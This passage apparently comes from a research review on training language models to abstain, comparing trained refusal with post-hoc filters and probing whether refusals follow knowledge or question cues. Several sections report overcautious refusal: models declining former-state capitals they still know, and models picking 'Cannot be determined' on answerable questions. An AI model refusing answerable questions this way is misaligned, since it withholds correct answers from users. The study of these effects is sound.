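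$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}.$$

$G_{\text{ans}}$ is the number of corrected errors minus the number of spoiled answers, divided by $cN$. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of declined questions that the starting model had answered wrongly.

In an invented example, a starting model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly. A filter and a trained model each decline 40 questions, and in each case the starting model got 34 of the 40 wrong. Among the 60 questions it answers, the trained model corrects five of the starting model's errors but gets wrong two questions that the starting model got right.

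| | $r_0/c$ | $G_{\text{ans}}$ | $\frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$ | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 0.50/0.60 = 0.833 | 0 | 0.667 × 0.85 = 0.567 | 0.267 |
| Trained model | 0.50/0.60 = 0.833 | 3/60 = 0.050 | 0.667 × 0.85 = 0.567 | 0.217 |

The filter leaves 16 wrong answers out of 60 and the trained model leaves 13. The trained model is the better system, though it is no better at declining the right questions.

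The researchers found nearly this pattern in TruthRL. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, which makes nine combinations, and compared each trained model with filters on the same starting model. On average, the starting model had been wrong on 84.29 per cent of the questions that TruthRL declined. The figure for filters depended on the estimator:

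- With the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, it was 59.47 per cent.
- With the probability of "true" when the model judged its own answer, it was 74.84 per cent.
- With semantic entropy, it was 84.64 per cent. This estimator samples ten more answers, groups those with the same meaning and measures how evenly they spread over the groups.

TruthRL's remaining advantage was in its answers, with $G_{\text{ans}}$ averaging 5.07 per cent. For Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA, at 72.7 per cent coverage, TruthRL had a risk of 16.2 per cent, compared with 22.1 per cent for the semantic-entropy filter, although the filter was slightly better at choosing which answers to withhold.

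In that case, the weakest estimator did little better than chance, as 44 per cent of the answers it withheld were wrong, compared with 40 per cent for withholding at random. The models reason in writing before they state a final answer, so by then they probably give the answer's tokens a probability close to 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound. A developer who compared TruthRL only with this filter would conclude that training had taught the model a lot about when to decline.

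The split's one flaw is that $G_{\text{dis}}$ scores a trained model's abstentions by what the starting model got wrong, although training changes what a model can answer. If TruthRL declines a question that it learned to answer during training, the formula still counts the abstention as a good one. This error would inflate TruthRL's 84.29 per cent, so it does not weaken the finding that filters catch up.

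### Accuracy training followed by a filter

If better answers explain TruthRL's advantage, a filter on a model trained only for accuracy should match it. The same researchers call this approach Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select (TAPS). They run GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward, then fit an estimator to the resulting model. The best version uses a probe on the last token of the response as the estimator. The table gives the average risk over the nine combinations, with each filter set to the same coverage as the trained model in its row. The TruthRL row averages three versions with different rewards for abstaining.

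| Trained method | Its own risk | Probe on the starting model | Accuracy training, then probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 27.4% | 31.4% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

Even a probe on the untrained model outperforms R-Tuning and UCPO. The set-up slightly disadvantages R-Tuning because it treats every "I am unsure" as an abstention, whereas Zhang and colleagues designed the method to express degrees of confidence.

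TAPS has a mean risk 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's and wins 17 of 27 comparisons. It was 5 points better on Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before it answers, but 0.3 points worse on average on the other two models. The 27 comparisons amount to nine settings counted three times, because the three versions of TruthRL mostly ended at similar coverage. Overall, TAPS, the filter, seems better on Qwen3-8B and tied with TruthRL on the other two models.

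Accuracy training raised accuracy in all nine settings, by 2.4 to 5.9 points, but it often weakened the model's own confidence signals, most of all in Llama. At R-Tuning's coverage on TriviaQA, the risk of a semantic-entropy filter on Llama rose from 7.1 to 9.7 per cent after accuracy training, even though the model knew more answers. Reinforcement learning may make a model's sampled answers more alike, so that their agreement is a weaker sign that they are right. The probe avoided this problem because the researchers refitted it to the new model's activations, and its risk fell from 8.2 to 6.0 per cent.

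The filter also gives the developer more control over coverage. Moving the probe's cut-off can set a single model to any coverage, whereas TruthRL requires retraining, which gave little control. In eight of the nine settings, changing the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to +0.5 moved coverage by less than five points. In a wider sweep on Qwen2.5, coverage stayed near 100 per cent at a reward of −1, dropped sharply at −0.9, and changed little at higher rewards. GRPO's normalisation would produce a jump like this, as it probably did in Zhang, Fan and colleagues' search experiments. Wei and colleagues got more control with documents in the prompt, where the same range of rewards moved coverage by about 18 points.

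### A learned selector for Qwen3-14B

Filters can also be trained. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared reinforcement learning with a trained filter on Qwen3-14B. Each prompt stated a confidence threshold $t$, and a response scored $1-t$ if it was correct, $-t$ if it was wrong and 0 if the model declined to answer. Training used thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, and the main tests used unseen thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85.

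The reinforcement learning had four variants, each trained three times from different random seeds. They differed in whether training compared responses in groups of four or eight, whether it presented each question at one threshold or all three, and whether the penalty varied with the stated threshold or stayed fixed at 0.75.

The simpler of the two filters prompts the original model to judge whether its answer is true, then converts the score to a probability using 500 held-out questions. The other, the learned selector, is a copy of the model fine-tuned to predict whether a proposed answer to a question is correct. It was trained on 8,000 of the model's own answers to 2,000 TriviaQA questions. Both filters release an answer only if its estimated probability of being correct is above $t$.

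The table gives averages over the two test thresholds, with scores in points per hundred questions.

| Method | TriviaQA coverage | Risk | Score | Natural Questions coverage | Risk | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt stating the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −14.1 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −27.9 |
| RL, groups of four, one threshold | 27.5% | 28.7% | −0.9 | 12.8% | 55.6% | −3.8 |
| RL, groups of eight, one threshold | 31.0% | 25.7% | −0.1 | 12.5% | 54.1% | −3.6 |
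| RL, groups of eight, all thresholds | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.9 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −2.3 |
| RL, same with a fixed penalty | 46.3% | 31.0% | −2.7 | 23.4% | 58.5% | −7.7 |
| Original model's filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +2.4 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −3.1 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +4.2 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −1.2 |

On TriviaQA, the selector released on average about 11 more right answers per hundred questions than the original filter, without releasing more wrong ones. The kind of improvement depended on the threshold. At 0.65, both filters released about 40 per cent of the answers, but the selector's error rate was 16 per cent and the original filter's was 23 per cent. At 0.85, the original filter released two of 2,000 answers, while the selector released 21 per cent with an error rate of 11 per cent.

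All four reinforcement-learning variants did far better than the prompt. None beat the original model's filter on TriviaQA, and on Natural Questions only the variant with groups of eight and all thresholds did, scoring −2.3 against −3.1. The differences between the variants changed direction from one seed to another, so Terven and colleagues draw no conclusion about which is best. The variants also responded weakly to the threshold. Raising it from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered TriviaQA coverage by about two points, whether or not the training penalty had varied with the threshold. Terven and colleagues suggest this may be because a correct answer always scores one point more than a wrong one, so subtracting the group's mean cancels the threshold when every response is an answer. The threshold therefore affects training only through groups that mix answers and abstentions.

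This was a small test of reinforcement learning. Each run used 504 questions, limited responses to 32 tokens and took about two hours on one machine, compared with about 40 minutes for a selector. TruthRL used far more training, so these results do not contradict its findings.

On Natural Questions, no method scored above zero, the score for declining every question. The selector came closest. It ranked right answers above wrong ones much better than the original filter, with an AUROC of 0.787 against 0.648. But its probabilities had been calibrated on TriviaQA and were too high for these harder questions. At a threshold of 0.65, at most 35 per cent of the released answers should have been wrong, and 46 per cent were. Strict grading explains part of the shortfall. When the researchers reviewed a sample of responses, they found right answers that the automatic matching had rejected, and correcting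 those alone moved the selector's score from −1.2 to −0.4.

### The case for training all the same

Much of the filters' strength comes from training. The selector learned from thousands of graded answers, and TAPS needs a full reinforcement-learning run before its probe is added. A probe on the untrained models gave a risk 4 points higher than TruthRL's. A developer who already plans to run reinforcement learning can choose a reward that allows abstention or one that does not, at about the same cost. The choice made almost no difference to risk on two of the three models.

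Trained abstention and external filters can also be combined. In one TAPS experiment, a TruthRL-trained Qwen3-8B declined some questions itself, and a probe withheld some of its remaining answers. At low coverage on Natural Questions and PopQA, this combination was sometimes better than TAPS. Nearer to TruthRL's own coverage, TAPS was better, and on TriviaQA there was little difference. Adding the probe can only make the model more cautious, because there is no answer to recover for questions the model has already declined. This is a minor drawback in uses where errors are very serious.

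External filters also need access or computation that a trained model does not. A probe needs the network's activations, which companies that sell models over the internet rarely provide. Semantic entropy needs ten extra responses to every question. Anyone who downloads an open model can also run it without its filter, whereas trained abstention is part of the weights.

The comparisons so far cover short questions with a single answer, for which releasing or withholding the whole response makes sense. If a biography contains one doubtful date, a filter that scores the whole text must either withhold all of it or let the date through, while a model trained to abstain could leave out the date and keep the rest. Models that search for information also need to notice when information is missing while they are still working, because a filter that sees only the final answer acts too late to prompt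 another search. The TAPS paper lists questions with retrieved documents and multi-step tasks among the settings still to be tested.

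## Does trained abstention follow knowledge or cues in the question?

A filter's developer knows that it withholds an answer when a measured score is low, but a trained model's "I don't know" comes from the same network as its answers and could depend on anything the network picks up from the question. There are two main hypotheses. Under the knowledge hypothesis, the model declines when something inside it indicates that it is unlikely to answer correctly, so its refusals would change if its knowledge changed. Under the cue hypothesis, the model learned in training to associate certain topics, rare names or question formats with "I don't know", and it declines questions with those features whether or not it knows the answers.

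### Two models with the same score

Ordinary test scores can't show whether a model abstains because it doesn't know the answer or because the name is rare, since the questions with rare names are mostly the ones it can't answer. Suppose a test asks for the birthplaces of 50 famous footballers and 50 minor ones, and the model knows 45 of the famous ones and 10 of the minor ones. One version of the model declines every question about a minor player. Another can detect, imperfectly, whether it knows the answer. It declines about nine tenths of the questions it doesn't know and a fifth of those it does, and the player's fame has little effect. The table shows how many questions each version declines.

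| Version | Famous, known (45) | Famous, unknown (5) | Minor, known (10) | Minor, unknown (40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines every minor name | 0 | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| Imperfect self-knowledge | 8 | 4 | 2 | 36 |

Both versions answer 45 questions correctly and 5 incorrectly and decline 50, so any measure based on these totals is the same for both. But on the 15 questions where the cue is misleading (famous players whose birthplaces the model doesn't know and minor ones whose birthplaces it does), the first version always makes the wrong choice, while the second makes the right choice on 12. Testing whether abstention follows knowledge or the cue therefore requires questions where the two disagree.

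Familiarity falls between knowledge and cues in the question. Whether a name looks familiar depends on the model's pretraining text, so familiarity isn't simply a feature of the question that any reader could see. But a model can recognise a footballer without knowing where he was born. Kang and colleagues found that tuned models fall back on the labels of unfamiliar training examples. This finding fits either hypothesis because they did not separate unfamiliar names from missing facts.

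### Training on another model's labels

If a model learns to consult its own knowledge, it should learn less from labels that describe a different model's knowledge. Cheng and colleagues built their labels from each model's own answers because they wanted the model to judge from its internal knowledge "rather than learning to recognize some specific patterns of questions". To test whether the source of the labels mattered, they also fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on labels made from the answers of two other models of similar size, Mistral and Baichuan2. The table gives percentages of the TriviaQA test questions, where "known" means known to Llama.

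| Source of the labels | Right answers | Wrong answers | Known, declined | Unknown, declined | Truthful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama itself | 28.6 | 6.0 | 19.2 | 46.2 | 74.8 |
| Mistral | 18.4 | 3.3 | 27.7 | 50.7 | 69.0 |
| Baichuan2 | 8.9 | 1.7 | 36.4 | 53.1 | 61.9 |

The truthful rate fell by about 6 points with Mistral's labels and 13 with Baichuan2's, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that the labels have to fit the model. But the borrowed sets also contained more "I don't know" labels, which by itself makes a model decline more questions. The model trained on its own labels answered 34.6 per cent of the questions. If it had declined more at random until it answered only 21.7 per cent, as the Mistral version did, it would have given about 17.9 right answers and 3.8 wrong ones per 100 questions. The Mistral version did slightly better, with 18.4 and 3.3. The same calculation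 for Baichuan2 gives 8.7 right and 1.8 wrong, against an actual 8.9 and 1.7.

Extra refusals alone can therefore explain the fall, so the experiment does not show that borrowed labels made the model worse at choosing which questions to decline. Even if they had not made it worse, that would be weak evidence for the cue hypothesis, because models that learned from similar text probably lack many of the same facts. Mistral's labels may be mostly right for Llama too.

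A better version would use the same number of "I don't know" labels in each set and test only questions that one model knows and the other doesn't. Llama has no access to Mistral's knowledge, so if it learned to decline new questions that only Mistral fails, it would have to be using cues in the questions.

### Capitals the model still knew

Another approach is to test whether a trained model could have answered the questions it declines. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, did this after training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer short factual questions or abstain. They used GRPO for 120 steps on 750 questions from each dataset. The reward was 1 for an answer the grader accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know". They varied the grader across 814 runs.

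Some graders were language models that estimated the probability that an answer was correct without seeing a reference answer. With an ordinary cut-off of 0.5, these judges accepted so many wrong answers that the trained models hardly abstained. The researchers therefore also tried stricter cut-offs, the strictest of which accepted only about 35 per cent of the untrained model's answers. For one judge, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, this meant a cut-off of about 0.98, so it rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, an answer to which it gave a probability of 0.96.

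Of the 750 training questions from PopQA, 17 asked for the capital of a state that no longer exists. Llama answered 12 of these correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of the 12 answers. Yue and Vance then asked for the capitals of 270 former states and 65 present-day ones that were not in the training data. Before training, Llama knew the capitals of 187 of the former states and all the present-day ones. After training, it declined to give 98 per cent of the former-state capitals it had known and about 1 per cent of the present-day ones.

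To test whether the models still knew the answers, the researchers blocked the first token of each refusal and generated again, for up to five rounds. With four judges at the strictest cut-off, Llama then gave the right capital for 95 per cent of the former states it had declined to answer about, and Qwen for 90 per cent. Before training, Llama said Rome in all 32 samples when asked for the capital of the Roman Empire. After training, it said "I don't know" in all six runs, but it said Rome again when the researchers blocked the refusal.

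The strongest evidence for a cue comes from an experiment in which Yue and Vance changed only the verdicts on the twelve correct answers. They copied one judge's rejections into a fixed list and set by hand how many of the twelve it rejected. The table shows the share of known capitals that the trained models declined.

| Correct former-state answers rejected in training | Llama, former states | Llama, present-day states | Qwen, former states | Qwen, present-day states |
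|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 12 | 31% | 1% | 15% | 1% |
| 4 of 12 | 85% | 5% | 41% | 2% |
| 8 of 12 | 91% | 2% | 81% | 6% |
| 12 of 12 | 97% | 1% | 76% | 2% |

These models all started with the same knowledge, but how they treated a whole category depended on a few verdicts. General strictness explains only the first row. With a more lenient list, rejecting all twelve answers raised Llama's refusal rate on questions about former-state capitals from 5 to 90 per cent. It declined only 6 to 8 per cent of other new questions, so a developer watching the overall abstention rate would not have noticed the change.

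The trained models also separated former states from present-day ones more sharply than the judges did. The OLMo-2 judge rejected 84 per cent of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46 per cent of those about present-day ones. The Llama models trained with this judge declined 89 per cent of the time on former states and 5 per cent on present-day ones. They seem to have learned a rule about the category instead of copying the judge's rejections of particular answers.

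Capitals may be an unusually easy case. Of the 750 training questions, 142 had the form "What is the capital of X?", so the models saw many accepted capitals to contrast with the rejected ones. Yue and Vance also designed this test after noticing the judges' rejections in the training data. But they found a similar loss in a second category. On new questions of the form "In what country is X?", Llama models trained with strict judges declined 83 per cent of the questions that the untrained model had been sure of and got right. Models whose grader rejected answers equally often but at random declined 42 per cent, and models trained with the reference answers declined 3 per cent.

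### Abstention learned from correct labels

These blind spots come from false rejections concentrated in one category. When Yue and Vance trained with the reference answers, the models declined at most 2 per cent of the former-state capitals they knew. To see what guided these models' refusals, they compared each one with a simple rule applied to its untrained version. The rule samples 32 answers to each question, then declines the questions with the least agreement among the answers until it has declined as many as the trained model.

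The trained models scored an average of 0.8 points out of 100 below this rule. So most of what they learned about when to decline was already available from their uncertainty before training. This agrees with the earlier result that TruthRL selects which questions to decline about as well as a filter on sampled answers does. The table shows how often the two methods declined different kinds of question. An answer counts as confident if at least 20 of the untrained model's 32 samples agreed on it.

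| Untrained model's answer | Declined by trained model | Declined by the sampling rule |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 22% | 16% |
| Confident and wrong | 45% | 26% |
| Unsure and right | 44% | 63% |
| Unsure and wrong | 68% | 81% |

The trained models declined unsure answers more often than confident ones, as the knowledge hypothesis predicts, but they followed the agreement between samples only loosely. Among confident answers, they declined wrong ones more often than right ones by 23 points, compared with 10 for the rule. They may have used an internal sign of error that doesn't appear in the samples, or they may have learned which kinds of question the untrained model tends to get wrong and declined those more often.

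Yue and Vance also made models answer ordinary new questions that they had declined. Models trained with the reference answers were right on only about 22 per cent of these, so most of their refusals were justified. Since "I don't know" earned half a point, a model should have declined whenever its chance of being right was below one half.

Blocking refusals to test what a model knows is less informative once the model has collapsed into declining nearly everything. Che and colleagues' collapsed models still answered questions they knew when forced to, but four of Yue and Vance's Qwen runs, trained on Natural Questions with reference answers, got only 4 per cent of the questions right when forced, against 26 per cent for the untrained model. In 45 per cent of the forced attempts, they produced no answer at all. A low score on this test therefore does not always mean that the model lacked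 the knowledge before training.

### Learning to choose the abstention option

A question's format can also become a cue. In *What the Abstention Option Measures*, Rath (2026) added refusals to the fine-tuning data of SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model. The refusals came from BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias. Some BBQ questions give no basis for choosing between two people, so the correct answer is "unknown". In some versions, refusals made up 1 to 7 per cent of the training data. Another version paired each unanswerable question with a near-copy that contained enough information to answer it.

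Rath then tested the models on 2,376 school science questions that all have definite answers, first with the four original options and then with "Cannot be determined" added as a fifth.

| Training | Accuracy, four options | Accuracy, fifth option offered | Chose the fifth option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 14% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76% | 76% | 3% |
| 1% refusals | 77% | 34% | 63% |
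| 7% refusals | 75% | 4% | 95% |
| 5% matched pairs | 75% | 55% | 36% |

The models with added refusals had normal accuracy when they had no way to abstain, so they had not lost their knowledge of the science. They had learned to choose an abstention option when one was offered, which Rath calls option capture. Preference optimization had the same effect. A model trained with DPO to prefer the "unknown" option chose "Cannot be determined" on 87 per cent of a harder set of science questions, compared with 7 per cent for the model without DPO training.

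The matched pairs reduced option capture but did not eliminate it, even though both questions in a pair offered the "unknown" option and only the content showed which one to decline. Training on a mix of formats avoided option capture, but the resulting model kept none of the original model's pattern of refusals on BBQ.

These refusals teach the model to notice missing information in the question, so the experiment does not test how a model learns to decline questions about facts it doesn't know. The models are also very small. An untrained SmolLM2 with 360 million parameters already chose the fifth option on 93 per cent of the harder science questions, so the smallest models can have this habit before any abstention training. The result still matters for tests of abstention, because a captured model would score very well on unanswerable multiple-choice questions, and only answerable ones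 would reveal the problem.

### Features that mark familiar names

Interpretability research shows more directly what a refusal depends on. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied Google's Gemma 2 models with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction often corresponds to something people can recognise.

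The researchers asked the base models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. For each direction $j$, they compared how often it was active on the two groups:

$$s_j = f_j^{\text{known}} - f_j^{\text{unknown}}.$$

Here $f_j$ is the share of entities in a group on which the direction was active. They computed this score for each of the four entity types and chose the direction whose lowest score was highest, so it had to work for every type. They found a direction for unknown entities in the same way, with the subtraction reversed. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the known-entity direction was active on "Michael Jordan" and the film *12 Angry Men*, and the unknown-entity direction was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

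Ferrando and colleagues then tested whether these directions affect refusals in the chat version of the model, which Google had fine-tuned partly on examples of refusals. Like Itai and colleagues, they added a multiple of a direction to the model's activations, here at the entity's last token and the tokens that end the instruction.

Steering the 2-billion-parameter model with the unknown direction made it refuse almost every one of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could also make it refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Steering with the known direction made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. Removing the unknown direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. The effects were similar but weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

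The directions came from the base model, before it was trained to decline. Fine-tuning seems to have linked refusals to the model's existing internal signal of familiarity, which would explain how a few thousand examples can affect responses to questions about names not in those examples.

This sense of familiarity also affects recall. Attention heads are the parts of the network that move information between places in the text, and some carry facts from a name to where the answer begins. When the researchers turned up the unknown direction on a familiar name, these heads paid less attention to the name. The direction therefore helps control whether the model retrieves a fact, as well as whether it declines to answer.

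The experiment does not show that refusals track knowledge of the particular fact. Ferrando and colleagues discarded every entity between known and unknown, such as one about which the model got a single fact right, where familiarity and knowledge are most likely to differ. They acknowledge that this kind of awareness need not imply other forms of self-knowledge. In a separate search on the smaller chat model, they found a direction that predicted whether the answer would be right, with an AUROC of 0.73. The direction was also active on text about undisclosed or uncertain matters, such as a fire whose cause investigators had not yet found.

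Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Itai and colleagues cite this work for the idea that familiar names switch off a default refusal. A model that worked this way would tend to invent facts about people it recognises, and to decline questions about obscure people even when it could recall the answer.

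### A cleaner test

A test that separates the two hypotheses would need three parts:

1. **Matched questions.** Choose questions of one type about similar entities, such as the birthplaces of players from the same league and decade, half of which the model gets right when forced to answer. If it declines both halves equally often, its refusals follow the type of question. Asking about two facts for the same player, one known and one unknown, would also hold familiarity with the name constant.
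2. **A classifier that sees only the text.** Train a small separate model to predict the refusals from the words of the question. If the trained model's refusals still follow its own right and wrong answers among questions that the classifier rates the same, the words alone don't explain them.
3. **A newly taught fact.** Pick a question that the model declines and fine-tune it on a passage that contains the answer but not the question. If the refusals follow knowledge, the model should now answer that question and keep declining similar ones.

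The third part needs controls because the passage also makes the name more familiar. A passage about another player should give a different fact, such as his height, and the model should still decline to say where he was born. The researchers would also have to check whether the model has become more willing to answer in general, since Gekhman and colleagues found that fine-tuning on new facts can cause this.

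None of the experiments above includes the text-only classifier or the newly taught fact. Yue and Vance came closest to using the matched questions. In some runs, their grader rejected 80 per cent of the right answers to eight types of PopQA question and 20 per cent of the right answers to the others. In other runs, it applied the higher rate to a random half of the questions of every type, so no visible feature separated the two halves. When the rejections followed question type, 77 to 87 per cent of the effect on the training questions carried over to new questions, depending on the method of estimation. When they followed the random split, only about 3 or 4 per cent did.

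The models therefore carried over a pattern mainly when they could see it in the questions. But the random split was unrelated to what the models knew, so it could not test whether refusals follow knowledge. A matched test would replace the random half with the questions the model gets wrong. Yue and Vance released the answers from all their runs, so other researchers could fit a text-only classifier to the refusals without training new language models.

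## How far trained abstention carries over to new subjects and tasks

Yue and Vance's Llama models applied their false rule about capitals to nearly every former state they hadn't seen in training, but not to present-day states. Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi train models to refuse questions about whole concepts and measure the same two properties, generalization and specificity. A model trained to refuse questions about rivers should also refuse one about the Danube but still answer one about a lake.

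For missing knowledge, generalization means declining unknown questions that the training did not cover, and specificity means still answering known ones. Some researchers test this by keeping the question format and changing the subject. Others use a different dataset or change the reason for declining, for example from an unknown birthplace to a maths problem with a missing number.

### New subjects in the same format

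Zhang and colleagues call refusal a "meta-skill" that does not depend on the task. To test this, they trained models on the first half of each dataset's subjects and tested them on the second half. The table gives average precision on those new subjects.

| Model | ParaRel, R-Tuning | ParaRel, ordinary | MMLU, R-Tuning | MMLU, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 69.4 | 68.4 | 24.8 | 26.1 |
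| LLaMA-7B | 74.6 | 78.1 | 68.7 | 66.4 |
| LLaMA-13B | 77.3 | 64.1 | 77.4 | 67.4 |

R-Tuning does better in four of the six comparisons, but only the two with the 13B model show a large gain. On ParaRel, part of that gain comes from a weak baseline. The ordinary 13B model ranked its answers much worse than the ordinary 7B model, although the two answered nearly the same share correctly (42 and 43 per cent). These results are consistent with larger models learning a skill that carries over, but they don't establish that.

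The replacement variant shows more directly what a user would get. These are its results on ParaRel:

| Model | Answered, trained subjects | Wrong among those | Answered, new subjects | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 45% | 17% | 41% | 56% |
| LLaMA-7B | 44% | 14% | 28% | 30% |
| LLaMA-13B | 44% | 13% | 30% | 24% |

The 3B model declined about as often on new subjects as on trained ones, but more than half of the answers it gave on new subjects were wrong. With ordinary tuning, 61 per cent of answers to the same questions were wrong, so declining at random would have worked almost as well. The 3B model had therefore lost most of its ability to choose which questions to decline. The 13B model kept much more of this ability. Per hundred new-subject questions, it gave 23 right answers and 7 wrong ones. If the ordinarily tuned model had declined at random until it answered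 as few, it would have given about 13 right answers and 18 wrong ones.

A change of subject can also make a test easier. On MMLU, the 13B model's risk fell from 43 per cent on trained subjects to 33 per cent on new ones, because the new subjects, the second half of the set, happened to be easier for it. Ordinary tuning also scored higher on them.

Another variant that Zhang and colleagues tried shows why results on trained subjects can mislead. They first trained on half the data by plain replacement. For the rest, they computed the loss for the correct answer and the loss for "unknown" and trained on whichever was smaller, so the model could move towards the response it already favoured. On trained ParaRel subjects, the 13B model then gave 43 right and 6 wrong answers per hundred questions, against 38 and 6 for plain replacement. On new subjects, however, it gave 34 right and 22 wrong, against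 23 and 7, or about 1.4 extra wrong answers for each extra right one.

### New datasets

Zhang and colleagues trained models on a mixture of five datasets and tested them on a sixth, HaluEval-QA, to show that the ability to abstain improves with more varied training. R-Tuning beat ordinary tuning at all three model sizes, by 1.7, 1.0 and 4.6 points of average precision. But HaluEval-QA closely resembles HotpotQA, one of the training sets. Both supply a text and ask questions such as which of two magazines started first or which of two tennis players won more titles. R-Tuning also made its largest gains during training on HotpotQA, of 10 to 16 points. The researchers did not use HaluEval-QA to test a model trained on a single dataset, so it's unclear whether the mixture helped.

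Cheng and colleagues also tested their TriviaQA-trained models on Natural Questions. Far more of its questions count as unknown, so raw refusal counts for the two sets are not comparable. Dividing by the number of unknown questions gives a fairer comparison:

| Method | Unknown declined, TriviaQA | Unknown declined, Natural Questions | Right answers per hundred, Natural Questions | Truthful rate, Natural Questions |
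|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to say "I don't know" | 54% | 55% | 19.8 | 61.5% |
| Supervised tuning | 84% | 72% | 15.9 | 69.9% |
| DPO with supervised term | 70% | 61% | 20.9 | 66.5% |
| Best-of-ten | 74% | 63% | 20.6 | 68.0% |
| PPO | 74% | 56% | 23.1 | 65.2% |
| Confidence instruction | 88% | 76% | 15.4 | 72.3% |

The prompted model declined the same share of unknown questions on Natural Questions as on the dataset used for training, while every trained model declined a smaller share. Supervised tuning's lead over the prompt shrank from 30 percentage points to 16, and PPO's shrank from 20 to less than one. Some of this drop is probably due to mislabeled questions. Automatic matching agrees with human graders less often on Natural Questions, so more of the questions labeled unknown are ones the model answers correctly.

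Supervised tuning overtakes DPO on the truthful rate here, reversing the order on TriviaQA. Cheng and colleagues again point to preference optimization's push towards answering, but the measure also rewards caution on this dataset, where refusing every question would beat every model in the table. DPO gave five more right answers per hundred questions than supervised tuning and declined about eight fewer unknown ones, which some users would prefer. (Terven and colleagues' learned selector for Qwen3-14B, which also trained on TriviaQA, still ranked its Natural Questions answers fairly well but was too confident in them.)

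The same models did best on ALCUNA, a set of questions about artificial entities made by altering the attributes of real ones. Cheng and colleagues used 8,857 of these questions, whose answers no model can have learned. The models trained with supervised tuning and with DPO each declined 98 per cent of them, but the untuned model already declined 92 per cent when the prompt allowed it to.

This result shows that training on trivia did not stop the model from declining a very different kind of question. It is weak evidence of whether the model recognises the limits of its own knowledge. The test contains no question that the model should answer, so a model that always refuses would score 100. The entities are also unfamiliar by design, so declining every strange name would score as well as real self-knowledge. These questions also seem much easier, since the prompted model declined 92 per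 cent of those about invented entities but only about 55 per cent of the real questions it could not answer reliably.

### Judging whether a passage is enough

Moving to a new dataset did more damage in an experiment on a related judgement, whether a passage contains the answer to a question. Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Pass Once*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a passage and a question and asked for a 1 if the passage held enough information and a 2 if it did not. The questions came from four datasets, and exactly half of each test set was unanswerable. The researchers compared four ways of getting the verdict:

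- They prompted the untrained model.
- They trained the model to output the right number with LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to the weights.
- They trained a small network that edits the model's activations, with the same target.
- They computed a fixed direction from the difference in average activations, much as Itai and colleagues did, and compared each question's score along it with a cut-off.

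The table shows the share of correct verdicts, averaged over the datasets.

| Method | Tested on the training dataset | Tested on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt (no training) | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| LoRA | 91.2% | 68.9% |
| Trained editing network | 84.2% | 67.8% |
| Fixed direction | 82.5% | 80.2% |

Both trained outputs did worse than the plain prompt on new datasets, and the one that fit its training dataset most closely did worst. LoRA trained on RepLiQA got 99.7 per cent of that dataset's test questions right but averaged 63 per cent on the other three datasets, where the prompt averaged 66. It had probably learned signs of unanswerable questions that are specific to RepLiQA. The same reversal appeared in smaller Qwen models and in Mistral-7B.

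The comparison favours the fixed direction in one respect. For each new dataset, the researchers reset its cut-off to the median score of unlabelled questions, which is the ideal place when exactly half the questions are unanswerable. They made no such adjustment to the trained models, which kept giving whichever answer, 1 or 2, they scored higher. A trained model whose scores had all shifted towards "not enough" would do badly on this test even if it still ranked the questions correctly. Resetting its cut-off in the same way would show how much of the drop in performance comes from shifted scores and how much from worse ranking.

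### New reasons for not answering

Models trained to refuse for one reason often refuse for others too. Zhang and colleagues tested R-Tuning on questions with no answer, such as why mice can catch cats, or how long the "Leogoteo", an animal that doesn't exist, lives in the wild. The tuned models declined 87 to 99 per cent of these, compared with 1 to 35 per cent after ordinary tuning. The test used only unanswerable questions, so it doesn't show how often the models also declined questions that have answers. One of the three question sets, SelfAware, includes 2,337 answerable questions that could have been used to measure this.

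Abstention learned from flawed questions carries over in a similar way. Song and colleagues found that a model trained on unsolvable maths problems learned to decline unanswerable factual questions. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, also rewarded their model for saying what was missing. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 4,600 worked examples from 12 datasets, then ran GRPO on Song and colleagues' maths problems, about 30 per cent of which were unsolvable.

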